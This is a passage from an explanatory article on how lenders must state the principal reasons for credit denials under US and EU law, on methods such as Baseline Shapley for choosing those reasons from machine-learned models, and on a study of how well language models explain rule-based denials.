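The comments describe two acceptable methods for selecting reasons and allow lenders to use any other that gives substantially similar results. Both are designed for scoring systems that give points for each factor. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with an average and picks the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below it. One method uses the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the passing score, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

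Suppose that a lender scores five factors, adds up the points and approves anyone with 200 or more. An applicant gets 165.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who barely passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of credit limits in use | 22 | 44 | 22 | 47 | 25 |
| Payment history | 45 | 60 | 15 | 64 | 19 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 28 | 8 | 47 | 27 |
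| Recent applications for credit | 36 | 33 | −3 | 34 | −2 |
| Time at current address | 42 | 37 | −5 | 38 | −4 |
| Total | 165 | 202 | 37 | 230 | 65 |

If the lender compares this applicant with people who were barely approved, the largest shortfalls are in the share of credit limits in use (44 − 22 = 22 points) and payment history (60 − 45 = 15 points). In a notice with two reasons, the lender would list those. The applicant did better than that group on recent applications and time at address, so neither belongs in the notice.

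If the lender compares the applicant with everyone who applied, length of credit history moves from third place to first. People who barely pass also tend to have short histories, so a short history sets this applicant apart from applicants in general more than from those who barely pass. A notice with two reasons would now give length of credit history and the share of credit limits in use, and leave out payment history.

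Both notices use a method that the comments permit, but the comments also forbid leaving out a principal reason. Which reasons count as principal evidently depends on the comparison used. A lender that gave three reasons would name the same three under either method, so the choice of method matters most when the list is short.

The choice also affects what the applicant does next. An applicant who matched the barely approved group on credit use and payment history would score 202 points and pass. One who followed the other notice and matched the general average on length of history and credit use would score 217, but a credit history gets longer only with time.

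Neither notice does well on the removal test from the upload example. If the applicant improved only the share of limits in use, raising the score for that factor to 44 points, the total would be 187. Fixing only payment history would bring the total to 180. The lender would still refuse in both cases, because it refused over several shortfalls added together. Each factor is a real reason even though fixing it alone, to that level, would not change the decision.

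Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, find that the rules and their purposes better support comparing a refused applicant with applicants who scored close to the passing score. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, so the natural comparison is with someone who only just got approved. That seems right for an applicant who wants to try again, although the comments still allow a comparison with all applicants.

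### What the notice is for

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) traces the purposes of the notice to a 1976 Senate report and two later court decisions. Congress wanted to discourage discrimination, reasoning that lenders who have to explain their decisions are less likely to base them on race or sex. It also wanted applicants to learn what had counted against them so that they could improve their credit. And if a lender had relied on wrong or inadequate information, the notice would give the applicant a chance to correct it.

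A false reason defeats all of these purposes. Shanklin and colleagues point out that if lenders could give false reasons, they could hide discrimination by citing something innocuous. But when a short notice doesn't have room for every true reason, the best one to include depends on the purpose.

Suppose a lender's model gives lower scores to graduates of colleges whose former students often default on their loans. Anyone looking for discrimination would want to know about that factor, because it depends on a group the applicant belongs to. But the applicant can't change where they graduated, so a notice meant to teach people how to improve their credit would do better to mention a high credit card balance, even if the balance lowered the score less. A notice meant to catch errors should point to the record most likely to be wrong. For this purpose, a debt that belongs to someone else with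 the same name could matter more than an undisputed item that lowered the score more.

Shanklin and colleagues give an example of this conflict using a model with interacting factors. On the model's risk scale, a short credit history and high credit use add 4 points, but only if they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. One method of dividing the score among the factors, based on Shapley values, assigns 2 points each to credit history and credit use. A notice with two reasons would then list missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the figure for credit use were a reporting error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

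Ranking factors by how much correcting each one would help is also an incomplete answer. Shanklin and colleagues describe a penalty that applies if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking would give neither factor any weight, even though together they account for the whole penalty.

Letting lenders leave out how and why a factor counted harms the law's teaching purpose most. Someone looking for discrimination may learn enough from the name of a factor, but someone trying to qualify next time needs to know how far short they fell. The effect on correcting errors is in between. An applicant who reads "length of credit history" knows where to look for a mistake, but not that the lender had two years on file instead of twelve.

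### When one company scores and another refuses

Lenders often buy credit reports and scores from other companies, so the company that knows why a score is low may not be the one that refused the loan. Under a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a lender that used such a score in refusing an application must disclose the score and the *key factors* that lowered it, in order of importance. The lender normally lists up to four key factors, or up to five if one is the number of recent inquiries into the person's credit.

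The notice must also name the agency that supplied the report and, according to the Federal Reserve, state that the agency did not make the decision and can't give the specific reasons for it. The applicant has a right to a free copy of the report. The copy partly makes up for the brief wording that ECOA allows, because someone who reads "length of credit history" can check what the agency has on file.

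The comments on Regulation B do not allow lenders to list only the key factors behind a credit score, because those factors explain the score and ECOA requires the reasons for the refusal. Suppose a scoring company gives someone a middling score, mainly because of high card balances. The lender puts that score into its own model along with the person's income and the size of the loan, and the model refuses because the loan is too large for the income. High card balances would be a poor explanation of this refusal, even though they accurately explain the score. An applicant who acted on that explanation would pay down the cards, ask for the same loan and probably be refused again.

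If the lender had refused because of the score alone, the two sets of reasons might well overlap. The lender can't just report that the applicant missed the passing mark, so it would still need to know why the score was low, and sometimes only the scoring company can explain that.

Regulation B also covers notices written by a company that didn't make the decision. A third party can send one notice on behalf of several lenders, provided that it clearly matches any reasons it gives to the right lender. The lender is not liable for the third party's mistakes as long as the lender gave it accurate information on time and had reasonable procedures for preventing such mistakes.

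### Two European rulings on credit scores

In the European Union, a scoring company can owe the applicant an explanation directly. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes on its own and that significantly affect someone, and it gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

SCHUFA, a large German credit agency, argued that it made no decisions because it only supplied scores, and its customers decided what to do with them. The EU's Court of Justice rejected this in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) in December 2023. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a bank or other customer draws strongly on that score to decide whether to enter into a contract. The judges worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because the agency would not have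 to explain the score and the bank generally would not be able to.

The same gap exists in the United States, but there the lender remains responsible for the reasons, and the notice must tell the applicant that the reporting agency didn't make the decision. Under the *SCHUFA* ruling, an agency does make the decision if its score largely determines the outcome.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the court turned to what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. But her credit score was good, according to the consumer law post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court had already found that the agency had neither given her meaningful information about the logic of the check nor adequately explained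 why it couldn't.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the company responsible for an automated decision must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". As in the US comments, the explanation must cover what really happened in the applicant's case, so a general description of how credit scoring works is not enough. The court didn't think a complicated formula would help the applicant. It suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to running a counterfactual test and giving her the results.

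A company may object that the explanation would reveal trade secrets. According to *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, by the Swiss banking law centre CDBF, the company must then submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the applicant's interest in an explanation. An independent body therefore reviews the details even if the applicant never sees them.

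A US notice to the applicant with 165 points could list only "share of credit limits in use" and "payment history." An explanation of the kind the European court suggested would also include how much better those figures had to be for the total to reach 200. But people have to know about the European right and request the explanation, which is a practical weakness. An American who is turned down receives a notice without asking, although some notices only explain how to get the reasons.

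### How regulators have checked the reasons

An applicant can rarely tell whether the reasons in a notice are true, so checking them falls largely to regulators. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) describes examinations of car lenders that used machine-learned scoring models, some with more than a thousand input variables. The examiners found that the lenders had not done enough to make sure they were picking the right reasons and, in particular, had never validated that their methods for choosing reasons gave accurate results.

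The CFPB did not publish an example of a false reason, so the notices may have been accurate. It objected that the lenders had no evidence either way. It told them to test and validate their methods, and they responded with new policies and validation reports, which the examiners were still reviewing. The CFPB does not name the lenders or describe the tests. It refers to institutions in the plural even when there is only one, so the findings may concern a single company.

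Massachusetts made more detailed allegations against Earnest, a student loan company, and announced a settlement in July 2025 (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The $2.5 million resolved several claims about discrimination and poor oversight of models as well as those about inaccurate notices, so it doesn't show what the notices alone cost Earnest. Earnest denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

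The *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the Massachusetts Attorney General's settlement with Earnest, describes three ways the company's notices allegedly went wrong. When employees turned down an applicant, they chose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Some versions of the menu lacked educational factors that the company's models used, such as the rank of the applicant's school, the type of degree and the default rate among the school's former students. If the real reason wasn't on the menu, employees chose one that was.

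Later, Earnest used a model to generate the reasons. According to the state, this model sometimes failed to produce a specific reason, and Earnest then asked an employee with no insight into the scoring model's decision to work out why it had declined the application. The employee was in much the same position as the explainer in the upload example.

Any system that relies on reason codes can have the same problem as Earnest's menu. If the real reason isn't on the list, the explainer has to choose a false one unless it can leave the reason blank. Claude's API can leave the category empty in such cases, but Earnest's menu apparently gave employees no similar option.

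The settlement also requires Earnest to keep records that would make the reasons easier to check. For each application, it must store the inputs, the model's prediction and how it used that prediction. It must keep documentation of its automated decisions for four years, and it must maintain an inventory of its models with their parameters and dates of use. With these records, an investigator could run counterfactual tests on an old application and compare the results with the notice.

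### The rules after the changes of 2025 and 2026

On May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew dozens of guidance documents, including Circulars 2022-03 and 2023-03 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The withdrawal notice gives general reasons for the whole batch (Federal Register, 2025). The agency wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, it was cutting back on enforcement, and it didn't think anyone's reliance on the documents justified keeping them. It said some of its past guidance went beyond the law, but its examples concerned other subjects. It also said the withdrawal was "not necessarily final".

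The CFPB's circulars were never binding, and much of their content is also in the regulation and its comments. The CFPB stated in Circular 2022-03 that a lender can't excuse a missing or inaccurate reason on the grounds that its model is too complex to understand. The comments make no exception for complex models, so that excuse would probably still fail.

The withdrawal matters more for how lenders check their reasons. Circular 2022-03 warned that methods for explaining a model after the fact only approximate it, and that lenders must be able to validate those approximations. The comments require accurate reasons but don't separately require lenders to validate the method that produces them. A lender could now argue more easily that it must give applicants accurate reasons but doesn't have to prove their accuracy to regulators in any particular way.

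The CFPB's 2026 final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, took effect on July 21 and did not change the duty to give reasons. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page, the rule removes the basis for claims that a neutral policy has discriminatory effects, narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricts lending programs for disadvantaged groups. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, strongly criticized these changes in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. Shanklin and colleagues confirm that the notice requirements remain in place, and the CFPB's comments still require accurate reasons and forbid leaving out a principal one.

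A second rule, issued on May 1, 2026, drops denial reasons from the data that lenders report to the government about small-business loans. It doesn't change lenders' duty to give applicants reasons, which comes from a different part of Regulation B, but regulators will have less information for spotting suspicious patterns in those reasons.

The CFPB also said in the withdrawal notice that it would limit its enforcement to what the statute requires, partly because other federal agencies and the states have overlapping powers. Massachusetts announced the Earnest settlement two months later. The state brought its claims about the notices under its own consumer protection law and based them on ECOA and Regulation B, so it didn't need the circulars.

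## Computing the principal reasons from a machine-learned credit model

The selection methods in the CFPB's comments compare an applicant's points on each factor, but a machine-learned model often doesn't assign points to each factor separately. It may add little risk for a large debt if the applicant always pays on time and a lot if the applicant often pays late, so no single number describes the debt's effect on the score. Lenders that use such models can run a second algorithm, which scores altered versions of the application and uses the results to pick the reasons for the notice.

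Unlike the explainer at the upload gate, this one can query the credit model as often as needed, so it can get the actual score for any application. But its designers must still choose which altered applications to try and how to reduce the results to a few reasons, and different choices can produce different notices from the same model.

### Dividing the score among the factors

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, describe a procedure of this kind. They worked at the bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on it, according to Shanklin and colleagues. The procedure has four steps:

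1. Group closely related variables into factors, such as several measures of late payment.
2. Choose a reference, which is an approved applicant, real or made up, to compare with the refused one.
3. Divide the difference between the two applicants' scores among the factors, using a method called Baseline Shapley.
4. Give the factors with the largest shares as the reasons.

The score is usually the log-odds of default, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the model's estimated probability that the applicant will default. Log-odds of zero mean a 50% probability, and higher values mean more risk.

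Baseline Shapley starts from the reference applicant and switches one factor at a time to the refused applicant's value, recording how much each switch changes the score. A factor's effect can depend on which others have already changed, so the method averages that effect over every possible order of switching.

Suppose that a lender refuses anyone with log-odds above 0 and that its model considers only debt and late payments.

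| Debt | Late payments | Log-odds of default | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference's | Reference's | −2 | Approved |
| Applicant's | Reference's | −1 | Approved |
| Reference's | Applicant's | −0.5 | Approved |
| Applicant's | Applicant's | 1.5 | Refused |

The two applicants' scores differ by 3.5. Switching debt first adds 1 (from −2 to −1), and switching it after late payments adds 2 (from −0.5 to 1.5), so debt's share is the average, 1.5. Switching late payments adds 1.5 if done first and 2.5 if done second, so their share is 2. The two shares add up to 3.5, and the notice would list late payments first.

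This notice would be accurate, but it would leave out the important fact that the refusal depended on both problems together. The model would have approved the applicant with either one alone. Both reasons pass the removal test from the upload example but fail the sufficiency test.

With five factors there are 120 possible orders, but the model has to score only 32 mixtures of the two applicants' values. The number of mixtures doubles with each extra factor, and Nair and colleagues consider the calculation practical for up to 20 factors.

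Grouping reduces the number of factors and prevents repetitive notices. Nair and colleagues tried their procedure on simulated credit card data, using a neural network with ten variables. For one refused applicant, the network predicted an 86% chance of default. Without grouping, the variables with the largest shares were the number of accounts at least 30 days overdue (31%), the total amount overdue (29%), the age of the applicant's oldest credit account (27%) and another measure of late payment (17%). A notice listing the top two reasons would have cited late payments twice. After grouping, late payments had a combined share of 76% and credit age had 30%, while balances counted slightly in the applicant's favor.

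Another benefit is that the algorithm scores fewer impossible people, the problem Sun raised with tests that alter inputs. If it switches every variable separately, some of its mixtures have accounts that fell behind in the past six months but none in the past twelve.

However, a group's name can be too broad to be useful. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that a lender can't tell from a large share for a group of revolving-credit variables whether the problem was a high balance, a low limit or heavy use of the limit. Grouping also changes the calculated contributions. For the applicant with the 86% risk, the three measures of late payment contributed 4.55 to the log-odds when Nair and colleagues calculated them separately, but 4.48 as a group. The contribution of credit age rose from 1.57 to 1.79 even though it wasn't grouped, because grouping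 the other variables changed the mixtures that went into its average.

### A different reference can reverse the reasons

Baseline Shapley works with any reference profile, and Nair and colleagues leave the choice to the lender. They say lenders commonly use a profile at or near the top of the approved range, and suggest that the median might be more reasonable. A lender could also use the approved profile closest to the refused applicant, which would show the smallest change needed for approval. But the reference would then vary by applicant, which might be hard to explain to customers.

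Suppose the lender in the example replaces its reference, A, with another approved applicant, B, who has the same debt as A but has paid late a few times.

| | Compared with A | Compared with B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference's log-odds | −2 | −1 |
| With only the refused applicant's debt | −1 | 0.5 |
| With only the refused applicant's late payments | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| With both | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Share for debt | 1.5 | 1.75 |
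| Share for late payments | 2.0 | 0.75 |

Debt now comes first, although neither the model nor the refused applicant has changed. B's payment record is closer to the applicant's, so late payments account for less of the difference between them. A notice with only one reason would now list debt instead of late payments. "Fixing" late payments also means something different. Matching A's payment record would lower the applicant's log-odds to −1 and get the loan approved, but matching B's would lower them only to 0.5, which is still a refusal.

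Neither calculation contains a mistake. Each divides the whole difference between two applicants, but they compare the refused applicant with different approved ones. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* notes that shares that add up exactly don't show that the lender chose a suitable reference. The paper averages over several approved applicants, which makes the result depend less on any one of them, but the lender then has to decide how much weight to give each. With equal weights for A and B, debt would come first with 1.63, compared with 1.38 for late payments. Late payments would come first only if A had more than two-thirds of the weight.

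### Three measures of faithfulness that disagree

Shanklin and colleagues show that three published measures of faithfulness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, so measurement may not settle which set of reasons is more faithful for a lender. Two of the measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, quantify the removal and sufficiency tests from the upload example. In the formulas below, x is the application, s(x) is the model's score in support of its decision, and R is the set of factors the explanation names.

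- Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R). Higher is better.
- Sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R). Despite the name, lower is better.
- Infidelity = the average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])². Here I is a random change to the application, and φ is the list of contributions that the explanation assigns to the factors. The term φ·I is the change in score that those contributions predict, so infidelity is the average squared error of the prediction, and a small value is good.

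The infidelity metric requires numerical contributions. A US notice doesn't have to include them, so the metric can test the calculation behind a notice but not the notice itself.

Shanklin and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with a four-factor model that gives an application a score of 20. Removing one factor at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three explanations, each listing the two factors to which it assigns the largest contributions.

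| Contributions assigned to factors 1 to 4 | Factors named | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is the best of the three on exactly one measure. The one that names factors 1 and 2 has zero infidelity, the best possible value, because the random changes in this example remove one factor at a time and its contributions exactly match the four resulting drops in score. But factors 1 and 2 alone give a score of only 1, so this explanation does worst on sufficiency. Removing just one of factors 3 and 4 lowers the score only a little, because the other largely makes up for it. Removing both lowers the score by 19, so the explanation that names them does best on comprehensiveness.

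According to Shanklin and colleagues, every such measure involves three choices: which altered applications to compare with the original, what change in the score counts in the explanation's favor, and how to combine the results. Comprehensiveness, for example, uses one comparison, with all the named factors removed, and measures the drop in the score. Infidelity uses many comparisons and averages the prediction errors. Shanklin and colleagues fit eight published measures into this scheme.

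They conclude that none of these measures is the single correct one, because a list of reasons is ambiguous. "Debt and late payments" could mean that the lender would have approved the application without them, or that they alone would have been enough for a refusal. Anyone who measures faithfulness has to choose which meaning to test and justify the choice by the explanation's purpose.

This argument is convincing for models whose factors interact, but it doesn't make faithfulness subjective. At the upload gate, the token would score worse than the destination on all three measures, because the verdict never depends on the token.

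Shanklin and colleagues then examine what the rules for notices imply about the Wells Fargo procedure. They prove that picking the factors with the largest Baseline Shapley shares amounts to using one measure of faithfulness. Computing that measure involves replacing various groups of the applicant's factors with the reference's values. A notice rates highly if the score tends to fall further when a group contains more of the factors the notice names.

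The section on credit law described good grounds for choosing a reference close to the passing score. Nair and colleagues allow this, but their own example uses a much stronger reference, with a 1.6% chance of default. The lender in that example refuses anyone whose chance of default is above 25%, and one refused applicant is at 29.4%. In log-odds of default, this applicant is 3.24 above the reference but only 0.22 above the passing score. About 93% of the difference that the procedure divides up is therefore the gap between a barely acceptable applicant and an excellent one.

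The rules don't settle how to treat interactions. In the example with reference A, debt alone would add 1 and late payments alone would add 1.5, but together they add 3.5. Baseline Shapley splits the extra 1.0 evenly between them. This avoids counting it twice, but fixing either problem would remove all of it, as in the earlier example of credit history and credit use. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether an even split is right for a notice, and they don't examine whether the procedure's other two choices are.

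### How commercial tools did on real credit data

Several companies sell software that identifies the reasons for a model's refusals. Blattner and Spiess worked with FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organization, to test such tools in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023). They trained four models on records from one of the three main US credit bureaus, covering people who had applied for credit cards in 2011 and 2012. Two simple models used 44 variables, and two complex ones, a neural network and a set of decision trees, used 652.

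They then took 3,000 applicants whose default risk the decision-tree model had predicted to be above 10%, and treated them as refused. Tools from five companies and four open-source tools each had to name the four variables most responsible for each refusal.

Most of the tools used SHAP or LIME. SHAP estimates Shapley values by averaging over many people in the data, whereas Baseline Shapley uses a chosen reference. LIME makes small changes to an application and fits a simple, roughly linear model to the results. Nair and colleagues had warned that this kind of approximation won't work when the refused applicant and the reference are far apart.

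In one test, Blattner and Spiess looked for another applicant who closely matched the refused one on the four named variables. If the model approved that applicant, something other than those four variables must have mattered. In the other test, they improved the four variables where possible and checked whether the model would then approve the refused applicant. For comparison, they also ran both tests on randomly chosen variables.

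| How the tool chose the variables | Matches approved, complex models | Matches approved, logistic regression | Refusals reversed, complex models | Refusals reversed, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest SHAP values that raised the risk | 4% | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| At random | 33% | 27% | 2% | 2% |

On the complex models, the four tools that selected the variables with the largest risk-raising SHAP values did far better than chance, while LIME did only slightly better than chance. LIME did much better on logistic regression, a simple model that is linear in the log-odds and so suits a linear approximation. Two other tools used SHAP but ranked variables by the size of their effect in either direction. As expected, they did worse on the complex models, because this ranking can list a variable that helped the applicant as a reason for the refusal.

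The test with matching applicants uses real people, so it avoids the impossible mixtures that worry Nair and colleagues. But it is lenient, because many credit variables rise and fall together, and two people who match on four of them probably match on others too. A tool could name a variable that the model hardly used and still pass if that variable closely followed one the model did use. Blattner and Spiess partly addressed this by also improving the variables most closely correlated with the named ones. On the complex models, improving the variables named by the four best tools always reduced the predicted risk more than improving those correlated variables did.

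Even with the best tool, changing the four variables it identified reversed only 15% of refusals by the complex models. The reasons can still be true, because a model with hundreds of variables may give each a little weight, and some of the applicants were far above the 10% limit. But four true reasons can leave out most of what decided the case.

The tools also disagreed with one another. When two of the four best tools explained the same refusal by the same complex model, they shared an average of 1.8 of their four variables. Some of the differences were small, since one tool might name payments 30 days late and another payments 60 days late. When Blattner and Spiess grouped variables by type of information, the overlap rose to 2.25 out of four. An applicant could therefore get noticeably different reasons depending on which supplier the lender used, even if both suppliers had good tools.

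In a separate task, companies had to find changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. Their suggestions worked for 80% of applicants under the logistic regression model, with an average of 8 changes each. Under the complex models, they worked for 36% of applicants with the decision trees (an average of 62 changes) and 27% with the neural network (an average of 137). Many of the changes were larger than any that people in the data had made in a year. For about a third of applicants, a company's suggestions had nothing in common with the reasons it had given for the refusal.

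Blattner and Spiess had no independent record of the true reasons, so they could compare the tools with each other and with chance but couldn't say how often any of them was right. They also tested only which variables the tools chose. Lenders must then translate those variables into the standard reasons that applicants read, and the study couldn't test that step because the bureau had hidden some of the variables' names. A tool could do well in these tests and still produce the kind of inaccurate notice that Massachusetts accused Earnest of sending.

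### Reasons that applicants can't act on

The gap between the reasons for a refusal and the steps to approval fits an earlier argument in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019). The paper distinguishes principal reasons, which justify a decision, from counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have changed it. Both pick out a few factors, and Barocas et al. argue that both help applicants only under assumptions that often fail.

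Giving applicants only the principal reasons assumes that they can change one factor without changing others. Suppose a model uses income and length of employment, but the notice lists only income. An applicant who takes a better-paid job will raise their income but reset their length of employment, and the lender may refuse them again. One who stays and waits for a raise will improve on both factors, and may need a smaller raise than the notice suggested. Applicants can't compare these options unless they know that length of employment matters.

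Lenders also need a common scale to compare factors as different as income and years in a job, and they usually take it from their own data. One lender might treat $5,000 of extra income as equal to another year in the job, while a competitor might use $10,000, so the two could give the same applicant different reasons. Neither scale reflects how hard each change would be, which varies by applicant.

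A change that helps an applicant get a loan can harm them in other ways. Someone who wants a new job for its health insurance, for example, shouldn't stay in the old one just to lengthen their employment record. Advice about what to change can also go out of date, because lenders regularly retrain their models. Some scholars have proposed treating a counterfactual explanation as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the suggested change gets the loan even if the model has changed since.

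Finally, advice to increase or reduce something can backfire if the change doesn't always affect the model's score in the same direction. A model might favor people who have spent two to four years in their job over those who have spent five or more. An applicant given "length of employment" as a reason then couldn't tell whether more or less would help, as with the number of credit cards. Nair and colleagues argue that an increase in a factor should always move the score from a lender's model in the direction that experts expect, which would rule out many such models.

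Barocas and colleagues worry most about the power that these choices give to lenders. A lender that tells people how to qualify for a loan has to choose which kind of loan, and it could choose the one with the most profitable interest rate. The applicant might not realize that a cheaper loan was possible. The advice could all be accurate, so a test of faithfulness would not detect the problem.

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, offer a partial solution. For each factor, they list every change the applicant could realistically make to it and calculate the proportion that would lead to approval, which they call the factor's responsiveness. In their example, the model refuses a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. It would approve the same person with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans has a responsiveness of 2/3. Adding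 a guarantor would lead to approval, so that factor scores 1. Nobody can choose to change their age, so age scores 0.

They also compare the two approaches on one person whom a model refused in a public credit dataset. The four factors with the largest SHAP values included age and use of credit limits, but none of the four offered a way to get approved. Only monthly income and having multiple credit lines did.

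Responsiveness deals well with factors people can't change, and it can allow for side effects, such as an applicant getting older as their credit history gets longer. It doesn't account for how hard each change is, what else it would affect in the person's life or whether the lender will retrain the model. If every factor scores 0, the applicant may need to change several at once or may have no way to qualify.

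Cheon and colleagues illustrate the hopeless case with a model that considers only savings and whether the applicant is 60 or older. It approves younger people who have at least $60,000 in savings and refuses everyone else. If the lender compared a 65-year-old who has little saved with an approved applicant, Baseline Shapley would attribute the refusal equally to age and savings. The applicant might then save for years and still be refused because of their age.

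When an applicant has no route to approval, Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding the explanation and alerting the model's developers or regulators. This would spare the applicant useless advice, but a US lender would still owe them a notice with the principal reasons. The 65-year-old can't change their age, but needs to know that it counted against them in order to challenge the decision.

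## Language models explaining denials made by fixed rules

Arunkumar V tested how well language models explain decisions they didn't make. In each test, one of seven fixed rule systems made the decision and one of 20 language models explained it. The study scored 141,750 explanations. It used fixed rules because a researcher can run them on every possible application and work out which facts lead to a denial. A lender's machine-learned model may weigh hundreds of variables at once, so nobody has a list of the correct reasons for its refusals to check explanations against.

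### A true reason that leads to a second denial

In one test case, a family applies for public housing. US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) rules bar a family from admission if it has net assets above $100,000 or owns a home it could live in. This family is barred on both grounds. Gemma-4-12B, a small model from Google, received the rules and the application. It wrote that the family's assets exceeded the limit and cited the right regulation.

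The statement is true, but a family that acts on it will bring its assets under the limit, reapply and be denied again because of the home.

Arunkumar V calls the missing quality *recourse validity*. An explanation has it if some change to the facts it cites, and to nothing else, would get the same request allowed. The explanation doesn't have to state the change. Gemma's explanation lacks recourse validity because it cites only assets, and the rule on home ownership would block the request whatever the family's assets were.

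The request has to stay the same because people could otherwise get approval by asking for something else. One of the seven systems uses Gatekeeper, a tool that decides which software may run on a company's cluster of servers. Its rule against privileged containers, which have unusually broad control over the machine, doesn't apply to updates. An explainer could advise an engineer who wants to run a new program to submit an update instead. Arunkumar V treats facts such as whether a request is an update as fixed.

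### When one reason is enough

A *minimal sufficient reason* is a set of facts that guarantees a denial whatever else the application contains, but would no longer guarantee it if any one fact were removed. The family's assets are one such reason and the home is another. A reason can also combine several facts. Under the rules for SNAP, the federal food assistance program, studying at least half-time leads to a denial only if the student meets no exemption.

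An explanation gives recourse if and only if it cites at least one fact from every minimal sufficient reason, not counting the facts that define the request. In symbols, let C be the cited facts that the person may change, and let R₁, …, Rₙ be the reasons with the request's own facts left out. The explanation is recourse-valid exactly when C ∩ Rᵢ is non-empty for every i. (This assumes that the rules don't deny that kind of request to everyone, in which case no explanation could help.)

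Suppose the explanation cites none of the facts in one of the reasons for a denial. However the person changes the cited facts, the facts in that reason stay the same. Together with the request, those facts guarantee another denial.

If no change to the cited facts would reverse the denial, the unchanged facts must guarantee a denial by themselves. Removing the unnecessary ones one at a time, until no more can be removed, leaves a minimal sufficient reason. The explanation cited nothing in that reason, except possibly facts about the request itself. So if an explanation cites at least one fact from every minimal sufficient reason, not counting facts about the request, some change to the cited facts must reverse the denial.

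Logicians already knew this result in a more general form, and Arunkumar V claims no new theory. But the result can be used to tell from the rules alone, before a model writes anything, when a single true reason won't be enough for the person. One reason is enough only if it shares a fact with every other reason, so when the reasons have no facts in common, as with the assets and the home, none of them is enough.

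The table shows the results of applying this to every possible denial in the seven systems. The last two columns instead give average results for the 11 smallest models on a sample of denials, most of which had several reasons. Cedar is a language for writing rules about who may do what in a piece of software.

| Rule system | Possible denials with several reasons | Share of these where no single reason gives recourse | Explanations with a true reason | Explanations that give recourse |
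|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document sharing (Cedar) | 1,900 of 4,504 | 95% | 94% | 71% |
| Code repositories (Cedar) | 16 of 336 | 0% | 58% | 91% |
| Container sources (Gatekeeper) | 192 of 448 | 100% | 87% | 49% |
| Privileged containers (Gatekeeper) | 56 of 276 | 100% | 86% | 50% |
| Food assistance (SNAP) | 2,176 of 3,108 | 95% | 96% | 41% |
| Student aid (Title IV) | 3,246 of 3,428 | 99.8% | 89% | 19% |
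| Public housing (HUD) | 2,204 of 2,292 | 100% | 99% | 20% |

The small models did best at identifying what a person would have to change to be approved when the denials came from the code repository rules, where the reasons all share a fact about the person's role. On the housing rules, they almost always gave a true reason, but four times out of five the applicant could have fixed everything the explanation cited and still been denied.

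### What the 20 models wrote

The models ranged from open ones with 8 billion parameters to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. In the standard prompt, each model received the request, the verdict, the rules and a sentence on how the rules combine, and was told to write two to four sentences for an audit log. Another model then listed the facts each explanation gave as reasons, and a program worked out whether changing those facts could reverse the verdict.

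On the 210 denials in the multi-reason sample, 74% to 97% of explanations gave a true reason and 23% to 99% gave recourse, depending on the model. The two rates were almost uncorrelated across models. Gemma-3-12B gave a true reason 88% of the time and recourse 23% of the time. Gemma-4-31B gave a true reason 80% of the time and recourse 97% of the time.

A model can give recourse more often than it gives a true reason because, by the theorem, an explanation can give recourse by mentioning one fact from each of three reasons without stating any of them in full. Explanations that stated exactly one reason in full gave recourse 49% of the time, about the same as those that stated none (48%). Those that stated two or more gave recourse 75% of the time.

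The small models also chose their facts badly. Arunkumar V compared each model's choice with a random draw of the same number of facts from those that belonged to at least one reason for the denial. All 11 small models gave recourse less often than the random draw, by as much as 26 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B. They presumably cited several facts for the same reason and missed other reasons. The strongest commercial models did about as well as the random draw.

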